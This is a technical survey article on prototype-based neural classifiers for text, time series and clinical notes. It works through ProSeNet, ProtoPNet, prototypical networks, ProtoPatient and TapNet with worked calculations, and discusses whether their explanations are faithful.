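# Prototype-based classifiers for text, time series and language models

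## How a prototype classifier reaches a decision

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies inputs by comparing each one with a small set of reference cases, called prototypes, which it learned from training data. The more an input resembles the prototypes that count towards a class, the higher that class scores, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. These comparisons also explain the prediction. If the model labels a restaurant review negative, for example, a user can see which stored reviews resembled it and how much each one added to the score.

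Most neural networks have no comparable built-in explanation, so a separate method has to estimate afterwards what mattered. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this may make it easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one prediction, none of them correct. They therefore built the comparison with reference cases into the network itself.

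They and their successors worked on images, and most of the field still does. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 papers from leading venues on this family of networks, of which 42 deal with images, four with sequences and two with text. The count leaves out workshop papers and papers that do not cite the best-known image model, so it somewhat understates the work on text, but the gap is too large for these omissions to explain. Researchers have also applied the design to event logs, heartbeat recordings, documents and, in *Prototype Language Models* (2026), networks that generate text.

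### Encoder, prototype layer, linear layer

The common design has three parts. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, a sequence model that has all three in a simple form.

The first part is the encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, the embedding $\mathbf{e}$. ProSeNet's encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, updates an internal state at each step, and outputs the last state as the embedding. A six-word review and a twenty-word review therefore have embeddings of the same length. Training adjusts the encoder so that inputs with the same label tend to have embeddings near each other.

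The prototype layer comes next. It holds $k$ prototypes $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_k$, each a vector of the same length as the embedding, and it measures the squared distance from the embedding to every one of them:

$$d_i^2 = \|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2^2$$

It then converts each distance into a similarity:

$$a_i = \exp(-d_i^2)$$

An embedding identical to a prototype has a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to about 0.37 at a squared distance of 1 and about 0.02 at a squared distance of 4, so a prototype influences only inputs whose embeddings are close to it.

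Finally, a linear layer adds up the similarities. It has one weight $W_{ci}$ for each pair of class and prototype, and the raw score of class $c$, its logit, is

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_{ci}\, a_i$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{c'})}$$

Ming and Qu allow no negative weights, so a prototype can raise the score of a class but never lower it. Evidence against one class must come from evidence for another, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In a two-class problem, an input far from every prototype therefore gets logits close to zero and a probability close to one half, which is sensible when the model has no similar example to compare it with.

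### Two restaurant reviews

Ming and Qu illustrate the calculation with the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which their model labels negative. Two prototypes account for the label. One stands for the review "good food but worst service"; it has a similarity of 0.69 to the input and a weight of 2.1 for the negative class. The other stands for "service is really slow", with a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Their contributions to the negative logit are

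$$0.69 \times 2.1 \approx 1.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \times 1.1 = 0.33$$

which makes 1.78 in all, about four fifths of it from the first prototype. If no other prototype contributed anything to either class, the positive logit would be 0 and the softmax would give the negative class a probability of $e^{1.78}/(e^{1.78}+1)$, or roughly 0.86.

Shared words do not explain the similarities. Each of the two stored reviews has three words in common with the input ("good", "but" and "service" for the first, "service", "is" and "slow" for the second), yet the first scores more than twice as high. The encoder may be responding to the turn from praise to complaint, which only the first stored review has; Ming and Qu found prototypes in their trained model that seem to capture such turns. The calculation cannot confirm this, because it starts from the figure 0.69 and does not show how the encoder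 produced it.

A second example comes from a model trained on Yelp reviews. The input praises the food, cleanliness, staff and atmosphere, and the model labels it positive with a probability of 1.00. The explanation lists three prototypes. The last column below is the product of the published figures.

| Gist of the displayed review | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
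| Excellent food, nice decor, a little pricey, amazing salmon | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Great food, service and views, a favourite restaurant | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| Great food and great service, just what the neighbourhood needed | 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |

The least similar of the three prototypes contributes the most because its weight is so much larger, so ranking them by similarity alone would put the reasons in the wrong order. The three contributions add up to only 3.61, which would yield a probability of 0.97. A probability that rounds to 1.00 needs a gap of about 5.3 between the logits, so under the published formulas at least 1.7 must have come from prototypes that the explanation leaves out. The model had about 80 prototypes with weights large enough to matter, and the explanation shows only the top three.

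### From decoded digits to patches of photographs

Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence older than neural prototype classifiers, solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones, much as a mechanic recalls cars with the same symptoms. The simplest version keeps the whole training set and looks up the nearest neighbours. A prototype classifier keeps only a few cases and learns the space in which it measures distance.

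Li and colleagues built this into a neural network using an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image and a decoder network reconstructs it. A prototype is a vector in the compressed space, so the decoder can turn it into a picture. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, 15 prototypes decoded to recognisable numerals, three of them sixes with differently drawn loops. Test accuracy was 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network (the usual type for images) of similar size. But the pictures depended on extra training terms. In a second experiment, on images of cars, the researchers removed the term that pulls each prototype towards some training example, and the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

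This first model feeds squared distances directly into the linear layer, without an exponential, so the weight between a prototype and its own class is strongly negative. For the prototype that looks like a zero, the weight is −25.66. An image of a six is far from that prototype, so the product is a large negative number and the score for "zero" falls. The scores for the other wrong classes fall in the same way, while "six" keeps a higher score because the image is close to the prototypes of sixes. In an example from Li and colleagues, the three nearest prototypes are all sixes, and the model gives the class a probability of 99.99%. But the model works more by ruling out other classes than by recognizing a six, so "it looks like this six" describes its decision only loosely. ProSeNet does use an exponential, which makes near prototypes contribute most to the sum and distant ones almost nothing.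 Both forms remain in use. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) builds on a pretrained language model and feeds distances to its linear layer as the digit model did.

The version that made the idea popular is ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*. It dropped the decoder, which had failed to produce realistic pictures on natural photographs, and it compared parts of an image instead of the whole. For a photograph of a bird, the convolutional encoder produces a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, each tied to a region of the picture. The prototype layer compares every prototype with all 49 vectors and keeps the best match, scored as

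$$\max_{\mathbf{z}} \; \log \frac{\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2^2 + 1}{\|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ runs over the grid and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These scores can exceed 1. In the published example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499 and a stored wing with 4.392, and the weighted sum of such scores decides among 200 species. Across six encoders, the change from an ordinary classifier to ProtoPNet moved accuracy by anything from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5.

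With no decoder, Chen and colleagues needed another way to make a prototype visible, and they found it in projection. At intervals during training, the procedure replaces each prototype by the nearest embedding from the training data:

$$\mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow \underset{\mathbf{e} \in E}{\arg\min}\; \|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2$$

Here $E$ is the set of candidate embeddings. In ProtoPNet these are the grid vectors of training images from the prototype's own class, and in ProSeNet they are the embeddings of whole training sequences. After this step, each prototype is the embedding of a real image patch or sequence, which the model can display. To display a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the map of matching scores to the size of the training image and crops the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. Moving the prototypes could change the classifier's predictions, but Chen and colleagues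 proved that, under certain conditions, a prediction that was correct by a large enough margin stays the same if projection moves the prototypes only a short distance.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Li and colleagues described their explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", a property usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may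 be the worst case, which can be read to mean that the judge would be better off with no explanation.

Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with its help, because good-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Human readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

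Prototype classifiers seem to have an advantage in faithfulness, since the prototypes take part in the calculation. Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. Two years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against this kind of inference. They argued that claims of inherent interpretability need the same testing as any explanation produced after the fact, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree.

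The argument of Das and colleagues holds for the step from similarities to logit. In the pizza example, the contributions, computed from the similarities and the weights, add up to exactly the logit. The argument does not cover the encoder, which Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) call a "black box" when they list the limitations of their own sentence classifier in *This Reads Like That*. It also does not cover the step from a prototype, which is a vector, to the displayed case, the text or signal that a person sees in its place. Projection appears to handle that step for photographs, but the step is much harder for language.

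### What changes when the input is text

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) explains that a prototype cannot simply be decoded into words because text is not continuous. There is nothing halfway between "slow" and "friendly", so a vector between the embeddings of two reviews may not encode any review. Li and colleagues expected nearby vectors to decode into similar pictures because images do vary continuously, and a small change in the pixel values of a six gives another six. Ming and Qu avoided a decoder for text partly because it might produce meaningless sequences and partly because of the resources needed to train one. Das and colleagues tried to keep the reconstruction term from the digit model but dropped it when training became unstable.

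ProSeNet can't cut out a piece of the input, as ProtoPNet does, because its encoder compresses the whole review into one vector, leaving no grid or region to point at. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do produce a vector for every word, but they compute it from the surrounding words as well. Ethayarajh (2019) found, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, that in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 a single fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variation in that word's embeddings across contexts. Those models are old now, but much of the work on text prototypes uses BERT and its relatives as encoders. If a prototype coincides with the embedding of "slow" in some training review, showing a reader only the word "slow" would leave out most of what the vector encodes. Friedrich and colleagues note that the contextual information in such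 embeddings is not easy to visualise.

Sensor signals are somewhere in between. One can plot a stretch of a recording, but the curve is not recognizable on sight the way a bird's head is. Elhadri and colleagues list sensor data, along with text, among the inputs for which it remains unclear how to define and interpret a prototype.

Prototypes can still be projected onto whole sentences, since each sentence has its own embedding and is readable. Friedrich and colleagues found projection unsuitable for prototypes made of a few words. They left the learned vectors unchanged after training and looked up the nearest training phrase only for display, so the model computes with the learned vectors rather than the displayed phrases.

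## Prototypes for learning from few examples and prototypes as explanations

Many papers on text classification use "prototype" for a vector that nobody intends to show to a reader. This usage goes back to *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017), where the goal was to sort inputs into classes absent from the training data, given only a few labelled examples of each. Researchers who build models for explanation often use the same name, so the two meanings are easily confused. For instance, *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) calls its text classifier "prototypical network-based", although the classifier learns hundreds of prototypes per class.

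### Class means and training episodes

Suppose a help desk opens two new ticket categories, "billing" and "login", and has three labelled tickets for each. These six tickets are the support set, and a new ticket that needs a label is the query. The encoder turns all seven into embeddings. The prototype of class $k$ is the average of the $n_k$ support embeddings that belong to it:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in S_k} \mathbf{e}_i$$

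A softmax over the negative squared distances then gives the probability of each class for a query with embedding $\mathbf{e}$:

$$P(k \mid \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}_{k'}\|^2)}$$

In a two-dimensional embedding space, the billing tickets lie at (0, 3), (0, 4) and (3, 2), so their mean is (1, 3). The login tickets lie at (4, 2), (6, 1) and (2, 0), so their mean is (4, 1). A query at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 2 to the billing mean and 5 to the login mean, and the probability of "billing" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. Adding a third category would require computing one more mean, with no further training.

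The encoder learns a space in which such averages work by training on episodes that imitate the final task. For each episode, the training procedure draws some classes at random, picks a few examples of each as the support set and others as queries, computes the means, and adjusts the encoder to make the queries' correct classes more probable. Snell and colleagues found that it helps to make training episodes harder than the test by including more classes. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, they trained with 60 classes per episode and tested with 5 or 20. On a harder set of photographs, with five unseen classes to choose from, the model classified 49.4% of queries correctly with one example per class and 68.2% with five. The best earlier results in their comparison were 43.6% and 60.6%.

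Researchers have applied the same method to text. *Metric Learning for Dynamic Text Classification* (2019) trains in episodes and then averages over the whole training set, and *ProtoBERT-LoRA* (2025) uses class means to find immunotherapy studies with only a few labelled texts. *Boosting Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Text Classification via Label-guided Distance Scaling* (2026) still uses class means, but with cosine similarity instead of distance, although Snell and colleagues had found squared distance clearly better on images.

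### A linear classifier without a readable prototype

With squared distance, the whole procedure after the encoder is an ordinary linear classifier. Expanding the square shows why:

$$-\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}_k\|^2 = -\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{c}_k^\top\mathbf{e} - \|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$$

The term $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves the logit $\mathbf{w}_k^\top\mathbf{e} + b_k$, with weights $\mathbf{w}_k = 2\mathbf{c}_k$ and a constant $b_k = -\|\mathbf{c}_k\|^2$. For a ticket at $(x, y)$, the billing logit is $2x + 6y - 10$ and the login logit is $8x + 2y - 17$. At (2, 2) these are 6 and 3, the same gap of 3 as before. The boundary between the two classes is the straight line $6x - 4y = 7$, halfway between the means. Most neural classifiers end in a linear layer too, and Snell and colleagues suppose that theirs works well because the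 encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task requires.

Because a class-mean classifier is linear, a high probability shows only that the input is much closer to one mean than to the other, and the input may still resemble neither. For example, a ticket at (0, 10) is far from both means, with squared distances of 50 and 97, but the gap of 47 makes "billing" practically certain. ProSeNet would give the same ticket almost even odds.

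Snell and colleagues justify the mean as the best single representative of its class. For any candidate vector $\mathbf{v}$ and $n$ examples with mean $\mathbf{c}$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{v}\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{c}\|^2 + n\,\|\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

and the last term disappears only if $\mathbf{v}$ is the mean itself. The same holds for a wider family of distances, the Bregman divergences, but not for cosine distance.

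The best representative in this sense may not correspond to any actual text. No billing ticket lies at (1, 3), and it may be that no possible ticket would. The nearest real tickets, (0, 3) for billing and (4, 2) for login, are poor substitutes here. Their squared distances to the query are 5 and 4, so a model that used them as prototypes would answer "login" with a probability of 0.73. A reader shown these two tickets as the grounds for the answer "billing" would therefore see evidence for "login". This problem disappears only when each class has a single example, because the mean is then the embedding of that example.

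*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) replaces the numeric mean of each cluster with a written summary that people can read. When a language model writes the summary, the model's errors and biases can pass into the prototype.

The table compares class means with the learned prototypes of models such as ProSeNet and ProtoPNet.

| | Class mean | Learned prototype |
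|---|---|---|
| Origin of the vector | Average of embedded examples | Training adjusts it together with the encoder |
| Number per class | One | Usually several; up to 700 in experiments by Xie and colleagues |
| Training goal | Accuracy on new classes with few examples | Accuracy on fixed classes, usually with extra terms that make the prototypes easier to interpret |
| Link to a real case | None, unless the class has only one example | Exact after projection, otherwise the nearest training example |
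| Claim | Simple and accurate with little data | Shows why the model made its prediction |

### ProtoPatient: from class means to similar patients

*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou et al., 2022) introduced ProtoPatient, which reads a hospital admission note and predicts the patient's diagnoses at discharge. The model starts from class means and has the same purpose as ProtoPNet. The study used 48,745 notes on 37,320 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Massachusetts. An average admission has 11 of the 1,266 possible diagnoses.

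ProtoPatient makes a separate embedding of a note for each diagnosis, because a single embedding of a note with 11 diagnoses would end up somewhere between their prototypes. For sepsis, for example, a trained attention vector weights each word or word fragment in the note, and the weighted sum of their embeddings is the note's sepsis embedding $\mathbf{v}$. The model scores the diagnosis as $\sigma(-\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}\|)$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the only sepsis prototype and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each prototype starts as the mean of its class. Training then moves it because, van Aken and colleagues argue, some patients are more representative of a diagnosis than others. Starting from the mean halved the number of training steps compared with a random start.

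Because a distance is never negative, the published formula cannot give a score above 0.5, even to a patient identical to the prototype. The scores can rank patients, but they should not be read as probabilities. The main accuracy measure, ROC AUC, requires only a ranking, since it is the chance that a random patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a random patient without it. The table below averages ROC AUC over diagnoses and adds PR AUC, which penalises false alarms more heavily when a diagnosis is rare. The last column gives results on a second dataset, i2b2 (1,118 notes, five diagnoses), on which the models were tested without retraining. PubMedBERT, a language model pretrained on medical articles, is also ProtoPatient's encoder.

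| Model | ROC AUC, MIMIC-III | PR AUC, MIMIC-III | ROC AUC, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, one embedding per note | 81.9 | 9.9 | 69.7 |
| PubMedBERT | 83.5 | 13.4 | 82.1 |
| PubMedBERT with attention per diagnosis, smaller embeddings | 84.7 | 17.2 | 79.8 |
| ProtoPatient | 86.9 | 21.2 | 87.4 |

Prototypes alone gave worse predictions than plain PubMedBERT. Combined with attention and 256-dimensional embeddings, they gave the best results, with the largest gains on rare diagnoses. At the usual embedding size of 768, however, PubMedBERT with attention scored slightly higher than ProtoPatient (84.1 versus 83.6). The advantage therefore depends on a combination of design choices, not only on the comparison with earlier cases.

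To explain a prediction, ProtoPatient highlights the words with the largest weights and shows the training patient closest to the prototype. In a published example, the note describes a pedestrian knocked unconscious by a bicycle, and the explanation sets "struck by a bicycle" beside "struck by vehicle" from an earlier patient's note. The model compares only one pooled vector per diagnosis with the prototype, so it does not match the phrases themselves, though the layout suggests it does. The phrases are matched only in the display, as in the phrase model of Friedrich and colleagues.

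Van Aken and colleagues tested the highlights for faithfulness by masking the most highlighted words in steps of 10% and measuring how fast performance fell. For sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia, it fell faster than when they masked words chosen by four standard methods that estimate word importance after the fact. They take this as proof that ProtoPatient's explanations are more faithful. But they applied the other four methods to PubMedBERT, so part of the difference may come from how sensitive each model is to missing words. The test also does not cover the displayed patients.

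Two doctors, a specialist and a resident, then examined the output for 20 patient letters. They judged the displayed patients only for the 23 main diagnoses. In 21 cases the displayed patient had typical signs of the disease, and in 17 the doctors found the patient helpful for deciding on a diagnosis. The unhelpful cases included very rare conditions and displayed patients who differed strongly from the patient being diagnosed. The study did not include a comparison with doctors working without the system, so these results are opinions about helpfulness and don't measure whether decisions improved.

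The doctors also rated the highlighted words for all 203 diagnoses in the sample, and found them mostly relevant in 150. The highlights were mostly relevant in 78 of the 88 cases where the model correctly predicted a diagnosis, and in 50 of the 71 where it predicted a diagnosis that the patient did not have. Relevant highlights are therefore a weak sign that a prediction is right, which matters if doctors use them to decide when to overrule the model. For very common conditions such as hypertension, the model often highlighted punctuation or function words.

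Van Aken and colleagues say that using only one prototype per diagnosis is a limitation, because most diseases present differently in different groups of patients. They suggest adding more prototypes per diagnosis and letting clinicians choose prototypical patients.

### TapNet: weighted means of sensor recordings

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *TapNet*, stayed closer to the few-shot method. Their model classifies recordings with several simultaneous signals, and its prototype is a weighted class mean,

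$$\mathbf{c}_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} a_{ki}\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

where a small trained network assigns the weights $a_{ki}$, which are positive and sum to 1. With equal weights this would be the plain mean. The classifier uses the same softmax over negative squared distances, so it too is linear in the embedding, and its prototypes generally coincide with no actual recording.

TapNet was designed to be accurate with few labels. In the published results, it came first or tied for first on 12 of the 15 datasets against eight other methods. Some of these wins are very small. On one dataset it won by 40.0% to 33.3%, a difference of one recording in a test set of 15. On a heart-rhythm dataset with three classes, it tied for first with an accuracy of 33.3%, no better than guessing if the classes are equally common. A semi-supervised version, which also uses unlabelled recordings to form its prototypes,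 improved accuracy on four of five datasets. The largest gain was on handwriting, from 35.7% to 38.8%.

In *Benchmarking Multivariate Time Series Classification Algorithms*, Pasos Ruiz, Flynn and Bagnall (2020) independently tested TapNet on 26 datasets. It crashed with memory errors on three, so they left it out of their ranking, which covers the ten classifiers that finished all 26. In that ranking, only HIVE-COTE, a large ensemble, was significantly better than dynamic time warping, an old method that aligns two series before measuring their distance.

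For explanation, Zhang and colleagues plot the prototypes and recordings on a two-dimensional map. On one dataset the map shows two classes very close together, and the model does confuse them. A developer could use this to decide where to collect more data, but the map doesn't explain individual predictions. In *Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification*, Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl (2021) write that Zhang and colleagues' model "does not address interpretability". Their network learns its prototypes and displays the nearest training recordings.

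### Recent claims that class means are interpretable

Some recent work on text describes plain class means as interpretable. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) average a language model's internal vectors separately over hateful and harmless posts, then label a new post by its similarity to the two means. The subtitle includes the word "Interpretable", but none of the three contributions they list concerns explanation. Two concern transfer between datasets, and the third concerns saving computation by stopping at an early layer.

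Class means transfer well. With a model fine-tuned on explicit hate speech, they reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 71.4 on a dataset of implied stereotypes, 28 points above the same model's ordinary output layer. However, the means were computed from up to 500 labelled posts per class from the new dataset, while the output layer was not trained on any of them. As an explanation, the two similarity scores behind each prediction offer little more than the two logits of any other binary classifier. Because all hateful posts share one mean, the scores cannot show whether a post resembles a slur, an ironic joke or a call to violence. To understand the model's errors on irony and incitement, Proskurina and colleagues read the misclassified posts.

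Mohanna and Ait Bachir (2025), in *A Centroid Based Framework for Text Classification in ITSM Environments*, list "Complete Interpretability" among the principles of their classifier for IT support tickets. On 8,968 tickets in 123 categories, it performed about as well as a support vector machine, a standard linear method. It scored slightly higher on an F1 measure that gives credit for nearly correct categories (0.731 versus 0.727) and lower on exact matches (47.1% versus 49.7%). It was also much faster to update. They evaluated accuracy and speed but did not test whether the explanations help support staff.

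The claim partly holds, because one of the two means the classifier keeps per category averages word statistics. Each coordinate of that mean belongs to a known word or pair of words, so a person could list the heaviest. The other mean averages sentence embeddings and can't be read this way. Mohanna and Ait Bachir also say that the makeup of a mean reveals which training documents influence it most. But removing document $i$ from a mean of $n$ documents shifts the mean by $(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{e}_i)/(n-1)$, so the most influential document is the one farthest from the mean. Staff who looked up the most influential tickets to learn what a category stands for would therefore find its outliers, such as the billing ticket at (3, 2), the least typical of the three in the help-desk example.

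*Learning to Explain* (2025) uses several mean vectors instead of one, which leaves room for varied classes. It groups the training sentences into clusters, takes the cluster centres as its initial prototypes, and labels each with the nearest training sentence so that readers have text to read. The centres can stay fixed or change in further training, but either way the displayed sentence is a neighbour of the vector the model uses.

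## Recurrent prototype networks for event sequences and short texts

A car stores a trouble code whenever it detects a fault, and the order of the codes can show how a problem develops. Ming and Qu built ProSeNet for such sequences and also tested it on restaurant reviews and proteins. They wanted prototypes that differ clearly from one another, with only a few active for any input. Training for accuracy alone doesn't produce such prototypes, so they added several terms to the training objective.

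### From a list of events to one vector

In the fault logs, each event is a vector of 393 zeros and ones, one position per trouble code, because several faults can occur at the same moment. The encoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much it keeps from earlier steps. Leaving out its internal memory, one can write the calculation as

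$$\mathbf{h}^{(t)} = \mathrm{LSTM}(\mathbf{x}^{(t)}, \mathbf{h}^{(t-1)}), \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h}^{(T)}$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ is the event at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the sequence. Only the last state reaches the prototype layer, so any trace of an early event has to survive all the later updates. This is easy for the fault logs, which contain 2.31 events on average. For proteins, with up to 512 steps, ProSeNet uses a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence from both ends.

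The prototype and linear layers then work as in the pizza example, with one change for fault prediction. A car can develop several faults, so the model applies a sigmoid to each logit separately instead of a softmax to all of them.

### The training objective

Training minimises a sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda_c R_c + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_d R_d + \lambda_{1}\|\mathbf{W}\|_1$$

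The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The paper omits its minus sign, and minimising the printed version would reward wrong predictions. The factors $\lambda$ weight the other terms.

The clustering term pulls every training sequence towards its nearest prototype:

$$R_c = \sum_{\mathbf{e} \in E} \min_i \|\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2^2$$

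It ignores the labels, so the nearest prototype may count towards a different class. The evidence term works in the other direction and pulls every prototype towards its nearest training sequence:

$$R_e = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \min_{\mathbf{e} \in E} \|\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{e}\|_2^2$$

Suppose three training sequences have embeddings at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and two prototypes lie at 0.5 and 20. The clustering term is 90.75, almost all of it from the sequence at 10, and the evidence term is 100.25, almost all of it from the prototype at 20. Moving that prototype to 10 reduces the clustering term to 0.5 and the evidence term to 0.25. Both terms are necessary in principle, because minimizing only the clustering term could leave a spare prototype far from all the data, while minimizing only the evidence term could put both prototypes on the same sequence.

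When the number of prototypes exceeded two or three times the number of classes, Ming and Qu often found near-duplicates among them. The diversity term penalises every pair closer together than a threshold $d_{min}$:

$$R_d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=i+1}^{k} \max\left(0,\; d_{min} - \|\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j\|_2\right)^2$$

With $d_{min} = 1$, two prototypes 0.5 apart receive a penalty of 0.25, and two at least 1 apart receive none. The threshold also affects how many prototypes respond to one input, because fewer prototypes can be close to the same sequence when they are farther apart.

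The last term, the L1 penalty $\|\mathbf{W}\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of all weights in the linear layer. It pushes weights towards zero unless they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so each prototype tends to contribute to only a few classes.

For the fault logs, the factors were 1.0 for the L1 penalty, 0.1 for evidence, and 0.01 each for clustering and diversity. For the proteins, Ming and Qu set the clustering factor to zero, so the model apparently doesn't need that term on some data. In their ablations, they removed the diversity term to see what changed, but did not do the same for clustering or evidence.

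### Additive evidence and missing events

ProSeNet's weights are never negative, so a reader can calculate each prototype's share of a logit. In the pizza example, one stored review contributed four fifths. Negative weights would make such shares misleading. If two prototypes contributed 3 and −2, the logit would be 1, and the first prototype would account for 300% of it.

With a softmax, the constraint does not limit what the model can predict. Adding the same number $t_i$ to the weights of prototype $i$ for every class changes each logit by the same amount:

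$$\sum_i (W_{ci} + t_i)\,a_i = z_c + \sum_i t_i a_i$$

The extra sum is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. In a two-class problem, a weight of −2 for "positive" is therefore equivalent to a weight of 2 for "negative". With 100 protein families, a weight of −2 for one family becomes a weight of 2 for each of the other 99, which raises the L1 penalty from 2 to 198. Training will usually avoid such a solution, and a reader would struggle to recognise it as evidence against one family.

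A class marked by the absence of something is harder to explain. Suppose healthy cars are those whose logs lack a certain code. A healthy log is far from every prototype that contains the code, so those prototypes contribute almost nothing, and their low similarity does not count as evidence for "healthy". The healthy class therefore needs its own prototypes, placed where the encoder puts logs without the code. The case shown as the explanation is then an ordinary log, and the reader has to notice which code is missing.

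The fault model loses more because its sigmoid predicts each fault separately. There is no competing class whose score could rise, so resemblance to cars that never developed the fault cannot lower the predicted risk. The published formulas imply that every risk is at least 0.5, since a sum of non-negative contributions cannot give a negative logit. Yet Ming and Qu show a prediction with a risk of 0.17. Their program must contain something that the formulas omit, most likely a constant for each fault code. Such a constant would not be tied to any prototype and would therefore be missing from the explanations.

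### Accuracy on fault logs, reviews and proteins

The table compares ProSeNet with recurrent networks without a prototype layer and with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections. Where the researchers tested both kinds of LSTM, the bidirectional result comes second.

| Task and measure | ProSeNet | Recurrent network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault logs, Recall@5 | 0.473 | 0.479 | not tested |
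| Fault logs, MAP@5 | 0.759 | 0.751 | not tested |
| Yelp, two classes, accuracy | 95.5% / 95.5% | 95.6% / 95.7% | 95.3% |
| Yelp, five classes, accuracy | 60.7% / 61.0% | 60.7% / 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Proteins, 100 families, accuracy | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.7% |

The fault data consist of about 12,000 sequences, with 7,200 used for training and 2,400 for testing. The model had 100 prototypes and predicted 92 common trouble codes. Recall@5 is the share of actual later faults that appear among the five codes with the highest predicted risk, and MAP@5 is higher when the correct codes are near the top of that list. ProSeNet is slightly worse on Recall@5 and slightly better on MAP@5. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for this task, so neither difference means much.

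In the example with the risk of 0.17, the codes P030X and P0420 recur in the log, and the model warns of P2187, a fuel-system fault that has not yet occurred. Three prototypes match different parts of the log, and all three have high weights for P2187. A mechanic can look at these earlier cases before deciding whether to check the fuel system.

For the Yelp experiments, Ming and Qu used 106,000 restaurant reviews of fewer than 25 words. In the two-class version, three stars or more counted as positive. Across ten random splits of the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, so the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between ProSeNet and the LSTMs are about as large as the noise. The researchers kept the reviews short to make them easier for participants in a later study to compare, so the result does not extend to long documents. The comparison also did not include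 a pretrained language model.

The published neighbours of some prototypes give a better idea of what the encoder responds to. One prototype is a review that calls the pizza good but complains of extremely slow delivery. One of its nearest test reviews, with a similarity of 0.76, praises the service and then calls the food bland. The topics are reversed but both reviews turn from praise to complaint, which suggests that the encoder responds to that turn. Another prototype begins "Really really good!", and all four neighbours printed with it begin "really good", so the opening words may matter as much as the meaning. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how common either pattern is.

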